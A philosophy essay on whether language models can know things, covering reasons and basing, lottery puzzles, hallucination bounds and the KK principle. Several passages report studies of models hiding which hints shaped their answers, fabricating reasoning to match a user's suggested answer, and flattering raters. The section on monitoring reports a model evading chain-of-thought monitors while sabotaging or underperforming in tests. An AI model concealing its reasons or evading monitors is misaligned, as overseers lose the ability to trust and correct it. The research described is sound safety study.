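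One response is to define intellectual virtues by function instead of motive. Van Eyghen (2025), in *AI Algorithms as (un)virtuous knowers*, considers virtues "understood functionally", so that a system has one if it behaves as a virtuous person would. On that basis, Van Eyghen expects algorithms to surpass people in visual accuracy and fairness, but expects people to remain better at creativity and intellectual autonomy. Ohlhorst, in *Virtues for AI*, suggests that developers could build in habits that support a system's other abilities, much as curiosity leads a person to new truths. His example is a ChatGPT plugin that checks answers against Wikipedia.

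Zagzebski could fairly object that this leaves out the motive she cares about, since a virtuous person and a skilled imitator may behave alike. But simple factual knowledge probably doesn't require an admirable motive. Someone who learns the world's capitals only to win a bet still knows them. That person does want to get the answers right, however, and it is less clear that a language model aims at truth even in this modest sense.

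Sosa's theory needs such an aim because a performance can be accurate only relative to one. The aim need not be an intention, since Sosa counts a heartbeat as a performance with an aim. But if an archer is trying only to make her arrows fly in elegant curves, hitting the target does not achieve her aim.

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that language models produce "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech produced without concern for whether it is true. They argue that ChatGPT is designed to produce text that seems human, so its output is produced without concern for truth even when it happens to be correct. Ohlhorst similarly holds that language models aim at linguistic plausibility. He credits them with skill in producing language and treats their limited accuracy as a by-product of that skill and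 of accurate training data.

This is a fair description of pretraining, but both papers discuss systems from the early years of ChatGPT, and later training has often had a different target. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model, R1-Zero, with rewards for correct answers to mathematics problems and for code that passed tests, so a plausible but wrong answer earned no reward for correctness. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp, whose work Ohlhorst discusses, say that an AI system can get its function from what it was designed to do or from its history of success. On either account, getting mathematics right is part of R1-Zero's function, so the charge of indifference to truth no longer fits it in mathematics.

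The case for crediting the model is weaker where nobody can check answers automatically. Human raters may reward an answer because it agrees with their own mistakes or flatters them, and a model trained on their ratings is partly aiming at approval. Even training that rewards correct answers favours guessing if it penalises a wrong answer no more than an admission of ignorance. Sosa distinguishes trying to be right from trying to be right through competence, and a quiz contestant who guesses when she has no idea is only doing the first. Penalising wrong answers would bring a model's training closer to the second.

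## Does a language model have reasons for its answers?

A pupil who says that 36 + 59 is 95 can usually defend her answer by working through the sum on the board. If she could say nothing in its favour, an internalist would doubt that she was justified in believing it, however often her sums came out right. Internalists therefore ask whether a language model has reasons for its answers, and not only whether it has a good record or a competence that explains the record.

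Laurence BonJour, who invented the clairvoyant Norman, gave this demand a precise form in 1978. He argued that a belief is justified only if the thinker has good reason to accept both premises of an argument like this:

1. The belief has a certain feature, *F*.
2. Beliefs with feature *F* are very likely to be true.

It follows that the belief is very likely to be true. A traveller can argue this way about Canberra if she remembers reading the name in an atlas and knows that atlases rarely get capitals wrong. Critics object that few people reason like this, and that each premise would need a further argument, without end. Many internalists therefore require less, such as seeming to remember the fact. People can meet this weaker requirement more clearly than language models can, since it is unclear whether anything ever seems true to a model.

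Wilfrid Sellars wrote in 1956 that calling a state knowledge places it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. Robert Brandom, who developed this idea, compares a person with a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" at red things. The parrot may be just as reliable, but the person also knows that red things are coloured, that scarlet things are red, and that nothing is red and green all over. She can therefore say what follows from her report and what would count against it.

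A language model trained only on text is nearly the opposite of Brandom's parrot. The model has never seen anything red, but it can explain at length what follows from something being red. Brandom also requires a speaker to stand by her claims, and to defend or withdraw them when someone offers a reason against them. A model doesn't meet this requirement when it drops a correct answer because a user writes "I think that's wrong" without giving a reason.

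Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that models meet only a reliabilist standard of justification. They pass on information whose grounds people have already established, without having those grounds themselves. This fairly describes how a model answers a question about Australia's capital, but most people's knowledge that it is Canberra is second-hand too. Hila allows for this by letting people rely on sources whose grounds they can't judge, as long as they consistently evaluate how reliable those sources are. A model probably doesn't do anything similar when it recalls a capital.

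### Having a reason and believing because of it

Suppose a juror has heard conclusive evidence that the defendant is guilty but believes he is guilty only because she dislikes his face. She has a good reason for her belief, but she does not hold it for that reason, and most philosophers would deny that she knows he is guilty. They call the link between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it the *basing relation*.

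Egré, Marty and Renne (2014), in *Knowledge, Justification, and Reason-Based Belief*, offer a simple logic for some of these distinctions. They write *r* : *p* for "*r* is a reason to believe *p*", and B for belief. To accept a reason is to believe that it is adequate, and anyone who accepts a reason believes what it supports:

*r* : *p* → (B*r* → B*p*).

A thinker can therefore have a reason without accepting it, or believe something for no reason at all. If *r* alone stands for "*r* is an adequate reason", then

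*r* : *p* → (*r* → *p*),

so adequate reasons support only truths. Egré and colleagues argue that Gettier cases refute the definition of knowledge as justified true belief only if inadequate reasons can justify.

Their logic represents which reasons a thinker accepts, but not which of them sustain her belief. Many philosophers think that depends on what causes the belief. Keith Lehrer disagreed, and in 1971 described a lawyer who believes his client is innocent because of a tarot reading. The lawyer then finds a complicated but sound argument for the same conclusion. He sees that the argument is sound, but his horror at the crime would stop him from believing the conclusion if he didn't have faith in the cards. Lehrer thought the lawyer knows his client is innocent.

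A chain of thought looks like a set of reasons for the answer that follows it. On the causal view, these are the model's reasons only if the answer depends on them. One way to check is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes. The answers depended on the written reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

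### Hints that models used without mentioning them

Another way to test a chain of thought is to add something to the prompt that changes the answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023, in one version by making option A the right answer to every worked example. The models of the time tended to choose A for the new question, but their explanations did not mention the pattern.

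Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models in 2025, adding hints such as a supposed expert opinion to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was usually longer than reasoning that acknowledged it.

Young extended the test to 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. A hint counted as influencing a model if the model gave the suggested answer with the hint and a different answer without it. This happened 10,276 times. The table shows how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint, according to two automatic methods. One used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the answer depended on the hint. The other searched for telltale phrases and passed only unclear cases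 to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

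The two methods' results differ most for the professor, perhaps because the phrase search counted any mention of the professor's opinion as an acknowledgement. A model can mention an opinion and still present its answer as its own calculation. So the discrepancy partly reflects the difference between having a reason and basing an answer on it.

These percentages are rough in other ways too. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the figure Chen's group reported, and suggests that more explicit hints may partly explain the difference. Each model also answered each question only once without a hint. Some answers may have changed simply because text was added, whatever it said, and in those cases the hint's content had no influence for the reasoning to report.

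Young also used keywords to check whether the models acknowledged the hint, and found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts did, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young concluded that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) discusses the same gap. But the prompts asked for a choice between four options, and a short reply may leave out the hint just as it leaves out most of the reasoning.

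The experiments show that the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones its answer depends on. A model that leaves out a hint may still have had a reason for its answer, because the hint itself can be one. An expert's opinion, for example, is a reason to believe something, and often a good one.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Researchers can look inside the network to find out what an answer depends on. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues built an approximate copy of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku from parts that are easier to interpret. They traced how these parts affected one another, then tested their findings by changing activations in the original model.

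Haiku added 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One produced an estimate near 92. The other used the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the researchers traced the answer in that conversation and found the same two routes. They suggest that Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, which is a different process from learning to add.

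Haiku gave that explanation after its answer. Lindsey and colleagues found both genuine and invented steps in the reasoning it wrote before answering. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Haiku really did work it out from the square root of 64. Another problem required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. Haiku can't calculate that cosine directly, but the user had suggested that the answer was 4, so Haiku worked backwards and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning changed to fit.

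An answer can also depend on a step that the model never writes down. Haiku correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with one of California, it answered "Sacramento". On the causal view of basing, this result is better evidence that the model had a reason than a written explanation would be. The model also linked Dallas directly to Austin, so its answer had more than one source. Egré and colleagues end their paper with a similar puzzle about whether someone knows a fact if she has both adequate and inadequate reasons for it.

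An internalist will object that the model may not have access to its internal steps. That seems right, but having access to one's reasons shouldn't require knowing the mechanism behind them. The pupil at the board has no idea how her brain retrieves 6 + 9 = 15, but her reasons for believing that the sum is 95 are facts about numbers. Haiku's explanation was wrong about how it had added but gave a sound reason to believe the answer. Whether this was Haiku's own reason depends on whether Lehrer is right about the lawyer.

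These cases were selected from the method's successes. The researchers report that it gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it may miss computations even in those.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Developers read chains of thought to catch models misbehaving. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reported that this was harder with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests it evaded monitors while carrying out sabotage or deliberately underperforming. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and that it saw no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI later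 reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading such monitoring in some tests.

These results make a chain of thought weaker evidence of a model's reasons, but they don't suggest that Astra has fewer reasons than Sol. A poker player who keeps a straight face has as many reasons for her bets as one who mutters to herself. If anything, to control what its reasoning reveals, a model has to keep track of what that reasoning would give away.

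Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's looped design, which runs activations through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token, alarmed several safety experts. They worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps. Researchers would then have to look for reasons in the activations, as Lindsey's group did in the Texas example.

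### Does new evidence change the answer?

A thinker who bases beliefs on reasons should respond when the reasons change. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested this by adding different passages to questions and measuring the model's confidence. They took their standard from Bayesian epistemology, which treats belief as a matter of degree and measures it by probability. Evidence *E* supports a hypothesis *H*, given background information θ, if and only if

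P(*H* | *E*, θ) > P(*H* | θ).

If *E* counts against *H*, the probability of *H* should fall, and if *E* is irrelevant, it should stay the same. The table gives average stated confidence and accuracy on science questions for two old OpenAI models.

| Passage added to the question | GPT-3.5 confidence | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% | 92.5% | 73.0% |
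| Correct evidence | 94.3% | 84.1% | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Correct evidence plus sentences that contradict it | 94.5% | 84.7% | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Conflicting evidence only | 82.7% | 57.2% | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Evidence about a different question | 71.4% | 53.0% | 86.1% | 70.0% |
| Right answer on poor grounds, such as a guess | 83.5% | 85.4% | 90.2% | 88.0% |

Correct evidence raised confidence, as it should. Irrelevant passages lowered it, although a Bayesian thinker would have ignored them. The last row is the most relevant to whether models have reasons for their answers. Both models used the answer in the passage, and their accuracy rose sharply, but they stated no more confidence than they had without it. Two other measures of confidence rose slightly. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models did not account for how unreliable such evidence was.

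Conflicting evidence had inconsistent effects. On school mathematics problems, a passage of false working raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. The rise in confidence was not necessarily irrational, because the experiment measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave. If GPT-3.5 switched to the answer that the false working supported, then by Bayesian standards it was right to be more confident in the new answer than it had been in the old one. A fairer test would measure the probability the model assigns to one fixed answer before and after it sees the evidence.

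### A proof that nobody fully understands

In mathematics, a reason can be good regardless of the state of the mind or machine that produced it. Egré and colleagues point out that the symbols of a fully formal proof are enough to judge whether it is adequate. Mathematicians can write such proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that every step follows from earlier ones.

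On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed the proof with Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that develop Lean and its mathematical library certified it a day later. They used several independent checking programs, two of which have been formally proved not to accept incorrect proofs. The Russian report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) adds that some further checks were still running on 22 November, but the completed ones had found no errors.

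IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that, in addition to the Lean check, experts must confirm that the code states the right problem and that the proof relies on no hidden assumptions. The checks cover the code but not the prose around it, and Alpöge acknowledged that some of his descriptions of the argument might need correcting.

Mathematicians now have an excellent reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis, because independent programs that there is good reason to trust have accepted a proof of it. Their reason is the programs' acceptance rather than the proof itself. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the argument. An internalist can allow that mathematicians know in this way that the hypothesis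 is true, though they don't understand why.

Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* recounts a human precedent from 2020, when the mathematician Peter Scholze asked the people who write such formal proofs to check one of his because nobody else knew the area well enough to vouch for it. But Scholze had already worked out the argument, which gave him his own reason to believe the result.

It is harder to say whether Claude has the proof as a reason in the same way. A proof typed at random could still be valid, so we can't infer anything about its author from the certificate alone. But nobody could find 17 million correct lines by chance, so whatever produced them must have been sensitive to which statements follow from which. Some of that sensitivity may have come from Lean's checks, if the work included discarding steps that Lean rejected. Still, the case counts against Hila's claim that models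 only transmit information whose grounds people have already established, because no one had established these grounds beforehand.

Very few of the questions people ask a model have answers that can be formally proved. For example, no formal proof could show that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The nearest equivalent is a document that supports the answer and that anyone can read.

### People rationalise and forget too

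Defenders of language models often reply that people are no better at reporting their reasons. In a 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the right, but said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position.

People plainly have reasons even though they sometimes explain their choices inaccurately, so a model's inaccurate explanations don't prove that it has no reasons at all. But the comparison with people doesn't show that any particular answer is well founded. Nobody would say the shoppers knew the stockings on the right were better. If a model bases its answer on a professor's supposed opinion but presents a calculation as its reasoning, the calculation deserves no more credit than the shoppers' remarks about quality.

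People also forget their evidence, and Goldman thought their beliefs could still be justified. An internalist can reply that these people still have a reason, because they seem to remember what they learned and have usually found such memories to be right. A model normally starts a new conversation with no record of how its earlier answers turned out, so it can't appeal to past success. A user could supply that record by pasting in test results showing that the model is right about capitals 98% of the time. The prompt would then contain something like BonJour's second premise, but the model would probably answer "Canberra" with or without it.

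Whether a user can check a model's stated reasons often matters more to her than whether the model actually used them. Someone who reads Haiku's account of carrying the 1 can follow the steps and confirm that the sum is 95. But if a model advises a bank to refuse a loan and cites the applicant's income, the bank can check the income but not whether the model would have given the same advice if the applicant lived on a different street.

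## Can predicting what is probable give knowledge?

Someone who holds one ticket in a fair lottery of a million tickets has excellent reason to believe that it has lost, even before she hears the result, but most philosophers deny that she knows this. If she then reads in a newspaper that ticket 418,207 won, she comes to know that it did, although newspapers surely misprint such numbers more often than once in a million. So she can know what the newspaper reported even though it is less probable than her earlier belief that her ticket had lost, which was not knowledge.

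The puzzle matters for language models because they work with probabilities throughout. If high probability isn't enough for knowledge, a system that only predicts text may seem unable to know anything.

Courts face a similar problem with statistical evidence, which makes a claim probable only because of how often such cases occur. In the Blue Bus case, a bus causes a crash, and the only evidence of whose it was is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the city's buses. Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed a version with taxis in 1986. Few people would hold the bus company liable on this statistic alone, but many would accept the word of an eyewitness who identifies buses correctly 80% of the time. Vandenburgh notes that the statistic isn't even a good enough reason to stop looking for witnesses.

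### Why the odds are not enough

In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher explained the difference by sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. If another company's bus had caused the crash, Blue Bus would still run 80% of the buses, so the statistical evidence would still point to it, but the eyewitness would probably have described a different bus. The odds look the same to the holder of the winning lottery ticket as to everyone else, but the newspaper would have printed a different number if another ticket had won. But sensitivity seems too strict a condition on knowledge. In an example of Sosa's, someone drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in her building and knows that it will soon be in the basement. She would have believed this even if the bag had been going to snag on the way down.

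*Knowledge, justification, and (a sort of) safe belief* (Whiting 2018) uses a version of safety instead. In Whiting's example, Miyuki holds one of a thousand lottery tickets. On the usual version of safety, her belief that her ticket lost is safe if it couldn't easily have been false, even if the reasons lie beyond anything she is aware of. If someone has secretly rigged the draw so that her ticket can't win, her belief is safe, but she seems no better placed to know that the ticket lost.

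Whiting therefore counts a belief as safe if it is true in all the possibilities that are similar enough to how things are according to the thinker's evidence. A draw that Miyuki wins fits her evidence as well as any other draw, so she doesn't know that she lost. Ordinary predictions can still be knowledge. Someone who knows that a leader has pressed the nuclear button can know that a catastrophe will follow, as long as a failed launch would depart markedly from how things generally work, given her evidence.

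Martin Smith's explanation uses the idea of *normic support*. Evidence gives a claim normic support if, given that evidence, the claim's falsehood would need more explanation than its truth. If Miyuki's ticket won, that would need no explanation, since some ticket had to win, but if the newspaper printed the wrong number, there would have to be an explanation, such as a typing error. But evidence can also give normic support to improbable claims. Suppose someone reads 1,000 independent newspaper reports, each 99.9% likely to be right. A mistake in any of them would need an explanation, so her evidence normically supports the claim that all 1,000 are right, although the chance of that is only about 37%.

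Sarah Moss argued in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) that people can know probabilities as well as plain facts. On her view, Miyuki can know that her lottery ticket very probably lost without knowing that it lost. This fits how she should behave. She shouldn't spend money as if she had won, but she should check the result before throwing the ticket away.

### One probability from two sources

Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.93 after "The capital of Australia is", and gives "Sweden" the same probability after "Ingrid Söderlund was born in". Both answers are correct. The model learned the first from many texts that state it, but its training data contained nothing about this Ingrid Söderlund, and it based the second on her name. The table shows what the four explanations imply about these answers, assuming that the model has beliefs.

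| Explanation | "Canberra", recalled from texts | "Sweden", guessed from the name |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Passes: if Australia had chosen another city, the texts and the answer would have been different | Fails: if she had been born in Norway, the answer would still have been "Sweden" |
| Safety relative to evidence | Passes, if what the model learned from those texts counts as its evidence | Fails: a birth in another country also fits the evidence |
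| Normic support | Passes: so many mistaken texts would need an explanation | Probably fails: many people with Swedish names are born elsewhere, and nobody finds this strange |
| Knowledge of probabilities | The model may know the fact itself | The model may know only that she was probably born in Sweden |

Two of these results need qualifying. Whiting assumes that a person's evidence is whatever she knows, so we can't use his account to decide whether a model knows anything unless we adopt another view of evidence, which he allows. On Moss's account, the model would need a belief about how probable the fact is, but 0.93 is only the probability of a word. Some of the remaining 0.07 may belong to continuations that give the same answer, such as "a city called Canberra".

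All four explanations nevertheless allow that a system that predicts text could know something. Producing only predictions doesn't rule out knowledge, because knowledge depends on the basis of an output, not its form. If someone asked the newspaper reader how likely it was that ticket 418,207 won, she might say 99.9% and would still know that it won.

The inference also treats two kinds of frequency as one. When 93% of the texts that complete the sentence about Australia's capital give "Canberra", that frequency is like a count of witnesses, because the writers were all reporting on Australia, even if many copied one another. The frequency behind "Sweden" is a count of other people with similar names, which is more like the share of buses. Training combines both kinds into a single probability, which doesn't show which kind it came from. The model's internal workings may show the difference,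 since Saynova and colleagues found that recall and guesswork relied on different parts of the network.

### Birthdays that follow no pattern

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers argue that such *hallucinations*, or plausible falsehoods, arise from the statistics of pretraining even when the training text contains no errors.

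Their argument starts from the idea that writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible false ones, and write |*V*| and |*E*| for their sizes. Imagine a test in which half the items come from the training text, which is all valid, and half are random picks from *E*. Any language model can serve as a classifier in this test, if we count it as accepting a statement whenever it gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|. Then

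err ≥ 2 × err_class − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

Here err is the probability that the model writes a falsehood, and err_class is the share of test items it classifies wrongly. The term *δ* is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the training text.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways in which the classifier can go wrong:

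- **It accepts a falsehood.** Each falsehood makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test. The model writes an accepted falsehood with a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice as much.
- **It rejects a valid statement.** If *δ* is small, the model writes statements below the cut-off about as often as they occur in the training text, where they are all valid and count for half as much in the test. But the model gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so all the valid ones together receive at most |*V*|/|*E*|. The rest of the probability must go to falsehoods.

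The quantity *δ* is a weak measure of *calibration*, the agreement between probabilities and actual frequencies. In the statistician Philip Dawid's example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Pretraining tends to make *δ* small, because if the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little probability overall, rescaling their probabilities would improve its predictions of the training text.

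Birthdays are a hard case because they follow no pattern. A model can't work out one person's birthday from another's, so it can't recognise the right date for someone it has never read about. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, showed how to estimate how often this will cause errors. They used a method of Alan Turing's, which estimates the chance that the next observation will be new as the share of observations so far that have occurred exactly once. This works because, if you take one birthday notice at random out of a large pile, the remaining notices will lack that person's birthday exactly when the pile held only one notice about it.

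Kalai and colleagues extended this result to questions and to answers of "I don't know". With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

where *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the share of them that are the only example to give a particular person's birthday, and *m* is the number of wrong dates for each person, which is 364. Suppose there are 100 million examples, *s* is 20%, and *δ* is zero. Then

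err ≥ 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.180.

The model must therefore give a false date in at least 18% of its responses. Kalai and colleagues round this to a rule that if 20% of birthdays occur once, a model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. With only a million examples, the guaranteed minimum is under 8%. They also show that a calibrated model's error rate need not be much higher than the rule's minimum. In this example, a model could keep its error rate to about 20.1% by memorising every birthday it has seen and, for the rest, either abstaining or picking a date at random.

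The unavoidable errors therefore concern birthdays that never appeared in the training data, not those that appeared once. The count of facts that appeared once is used only to estimate how many are missing. The theorem allows a model to remember a date from a single obituary, so it doesn't show that a model can't know such a fact.

The result also depends on several assumptions:

- The training text contains no errors, and there is only one way to state each fact.
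- Each correct answer is random and independent of the others.
- People ask about the same things, in the same proportions, as the training text covers.
- The model is calibrated, in the weak sense that *δ* is small.

More errors in the training text, or unfamiliar questions, would probably make hallucination more frequent. But real facts often have some pattern, which could make it less frequent. Kalai and Vempala's earlier theorem also allowed at most one fact per document and assumed that, on average, unseen statements were equally likely to be true and equally probable in future text. Without the assumption about future text, their guarantee weakens as the training text grows. *Innovation* (2026) notes that it eventually guarantees nothing.

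None of this implies that models will be wrong about Canberra. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that models rarely hallucinate on capitals, which all appear repeatedly in the training data. Kalai and Vempala also exclude facts that follow a rule, such as that 17 is less than 252,395, and despite their title, they reject the conclusion that hallucination is inevitable. A program that looks up a fixed set of answers, uses a calculator and otherwise writes "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would predict ordinary text poorly.

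### Calibrated but ignorant

The birthday example also involves a lottery belief. A model that has never read about a man called Zdan should give each date a 1 in 365 probability of being his birthday, so it should be 99.7% confident that he wasn't born on 7 March. It would very probably be right, but it wouldn't know that he wasn't born that day, for the same reason that Miyuki doesn't know her ticket lost. On Moss's view, it might still know that the chance he was born that day was 1 in 365.

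A model can be perfectly calibrated without knowing any of the things it believes. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets and one winner, and a model believes of each ticket, with 99% confidence, that it lost. The model is right about 99 of the 100 tickets, which matches its confidence, but it doesn't know of any ticket that it lost. Now suppose that 100 newspapers each report the result of a different lottery, and one of them prints the wrong number. A model that repeats all 100 results with 99% confidence may know the 99 correct ones, because those reports came from the draws. But both models are equally well calibrated, so calibration alone can't distinguish them.

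The same problem affects a scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose to discourage guessing. A test would tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident. It would then award one point for a right answer, deduct nine for a wrong one and give nothing for "I don't know". Each judgement that a ticket lost would earn an average of

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 9 = 0.90 points,

so the model should make it every time. The rule is a good way to reduce reckless answers, but it rewards confidence that matches the odds, whether or not the model knows the answer.

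A model doesn't have to be calibrated as a predictor of text to know things. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model trained not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated as a predictor of text. If it says "I don't know" about every birthday it hasn't seen, it no longer imitates the training text, in which people usually state the date. Its confidence in the answers it does give could still match how often they are right.

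### Perception and memory are probabilistic too

People also depend on processes that involve probability. The eye sends the brain noisy signals, and according to an influential theory in psychology, the brain interprets them partly by what it expects to be there. People fill gaps in their memories with what usually happens. If such processes could never give knowledge, nobody would know there was a cup on the table in front of them.

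This is a good reply to the claim that probabilities exclude knowledge, but it doesn't make every probable answer equivalent to seeing something. When someone sees a cup, the cup helps cause the signals that her brain interprets. Thomson thought her taxi case lacked evidence with a suitable causal connection to the particular accident. An eyewitness report has that connection, because the taxi helped cause the report, but a company's share of the traffic does not.

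A similar connection explains why "Canberra" is a better candidate for knowledge than "Sweden". Australia's choice of capital led people to write about it, and their texts shaped the model's weights. Ingrid Söderlund's birth had no such influence on the answer about her. In principle, researchers could test for this connection by training a second model without the texts that state a given fact. If the second model gave the same answer just as confidently, the first may not have needed those texts.

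Evidence can be a cause of the fact it supports, as when pressing a button causes a launch. The evidence and the fact can also share a cause, which makes the surname a less clear case than the lottery. If Söderlund's parents were Swedes living in Sweden, that would help explain both her name and her birthplace, so "Sweden" is a better-founded answer than a random date for Zdan's birthday. But a family can keep its name for generations after leaving Sweden, so the name alone seems too weak a link for the model to know where she was born.

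### When the user knows only the success rate

A user reads the answers "Canberra" and "Sweden" in the same confident prose. If the model is right about 99% of questions like hers, she has good reason to believe its answer, but whether she gains knowledge may depend on where the answer came from. "Canberra" reaches her through a chain of reports that began with the fact, so she is in much the same position as the newspaper reader. There is no such chain behind "Sweden", however good the model's record is.

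Even the answer about Canberra raises a puzzle. If the user knows from the model that Canberra is the capital, it follows that this answer isn't one of the model's mistakes. But if she has only the success rate to go on, her belief that it isn't a mistake looks like Miyuki's belief that her ticket lost. Whiting discusses a similar case, in which a man seems to know that he will watch a film tonight. If he will watch it, he won't have a fatal heart attack first, but that also looks like a matter of odds. Whiting answers that, besides statistics about people like him, the man knows that he exercises, has low blood pressure and shows no signs of heart disease.

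A user can also have better evidence than a success rate. If she knows that a great many texts name Australia's capital and that models rarely get such facts wrong, she has a specific reason to think this answer is right. She has no such reason to trust an answer about Ingrid Söderlund's birthplace unless she can find a record of the birth.

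## Can a model know that it knows?

*Transparency and the KK Principle*, by Das and Salow, describes someone packing for a holiday who wonders whether to take her address book in case she wants to send postcards. She goes through her friends one by one, finds that she knows where they all live, and leaves the book at home. A language model with the same ability could answer "Canberra" when it knew Australia's capital and "I don't know" when asked where an unfamiliar person was born, instead of answering both questions with equal confidence.

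The KK principle is the claim that whoever knows something also knows that they know it. With K*p* for "one knows that *p*",

K*p* → KK*p*.

The logician Jaakko Hintikka defended the principle in 1962, but only for a very demanding kind of knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle*, he meant knowledge based on conclusive evidence, which is so strong that no further inquiry could give a thinker a reason to stop believing. If her evidence left open the possibility that she did not know, further inquiry might reveal that she did not, which would be a reason to stop believing. Her evidence would therefore not be conclusive.

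Everyday knowledge rarely rests on such evidence. Applied to its own results, the KK principle also implies that a two-year-old who knows where her shoes are knows that she knows that she knows it, and so on without end, although she may not even have the concept of knowledge. Many philosophers therefore discuss a weaker version, on which whoever knows something is *in a position to know* that she knows it. (Sosa's reflective knowledge also has the form KK*p*, but he doesn't claim that everyone with animal knowledge has it.)

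Internalists tend to accept the KK principle, because they think people can tell by reflection whether their beliefs are well supported. Externalists tend to reject it. If a belief comes from a reliable process that the thinker knows nothing about, she may have no way to find out that it is knowledge. But several recent defenders of the principle hold broadly externalist views.

### The margin for error

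Timothy Williamson's argument against the KK principle starts from people's limited ability to tell similar things apart. *Higher order ignorance inside the margins* (Carter 2018) illustrates it with the temperature of a room. Suppose Nora can judge temperatures only to within 5 degrees Fahrenheit. Whatever the temperature is, she knows that it lies within 5 degrees of that figure, and nothing more precise. Suppose also that she draws every conclusion that follows from what she knows, and that the room is at 70 degrees.

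1. Nora knows that the temperature is between 65 and 75, so she knows that it is not 80.
2. She knows her own limits. In particular, she knows that if it were 75, she would not know that it was not 80.
3. By the KK principle, she knows that she knows it is not 80.
4. From steps 2 and 3, she concludes that it is not 75.
5. She also knows that if it were 70, she would not know that it was not 75. By the KK principle, she knows that she knows it is not 75, so she concludes that it is not 70.
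6. But it is 70, and nobody can know something false.

The argument's assumptions can't all be true, and Williamson rejects the KK principle. The assumption that Nora draws every conclusion is unrealistic, but it would be odd to defend the principle by saying that it holds only for people who reason badly.

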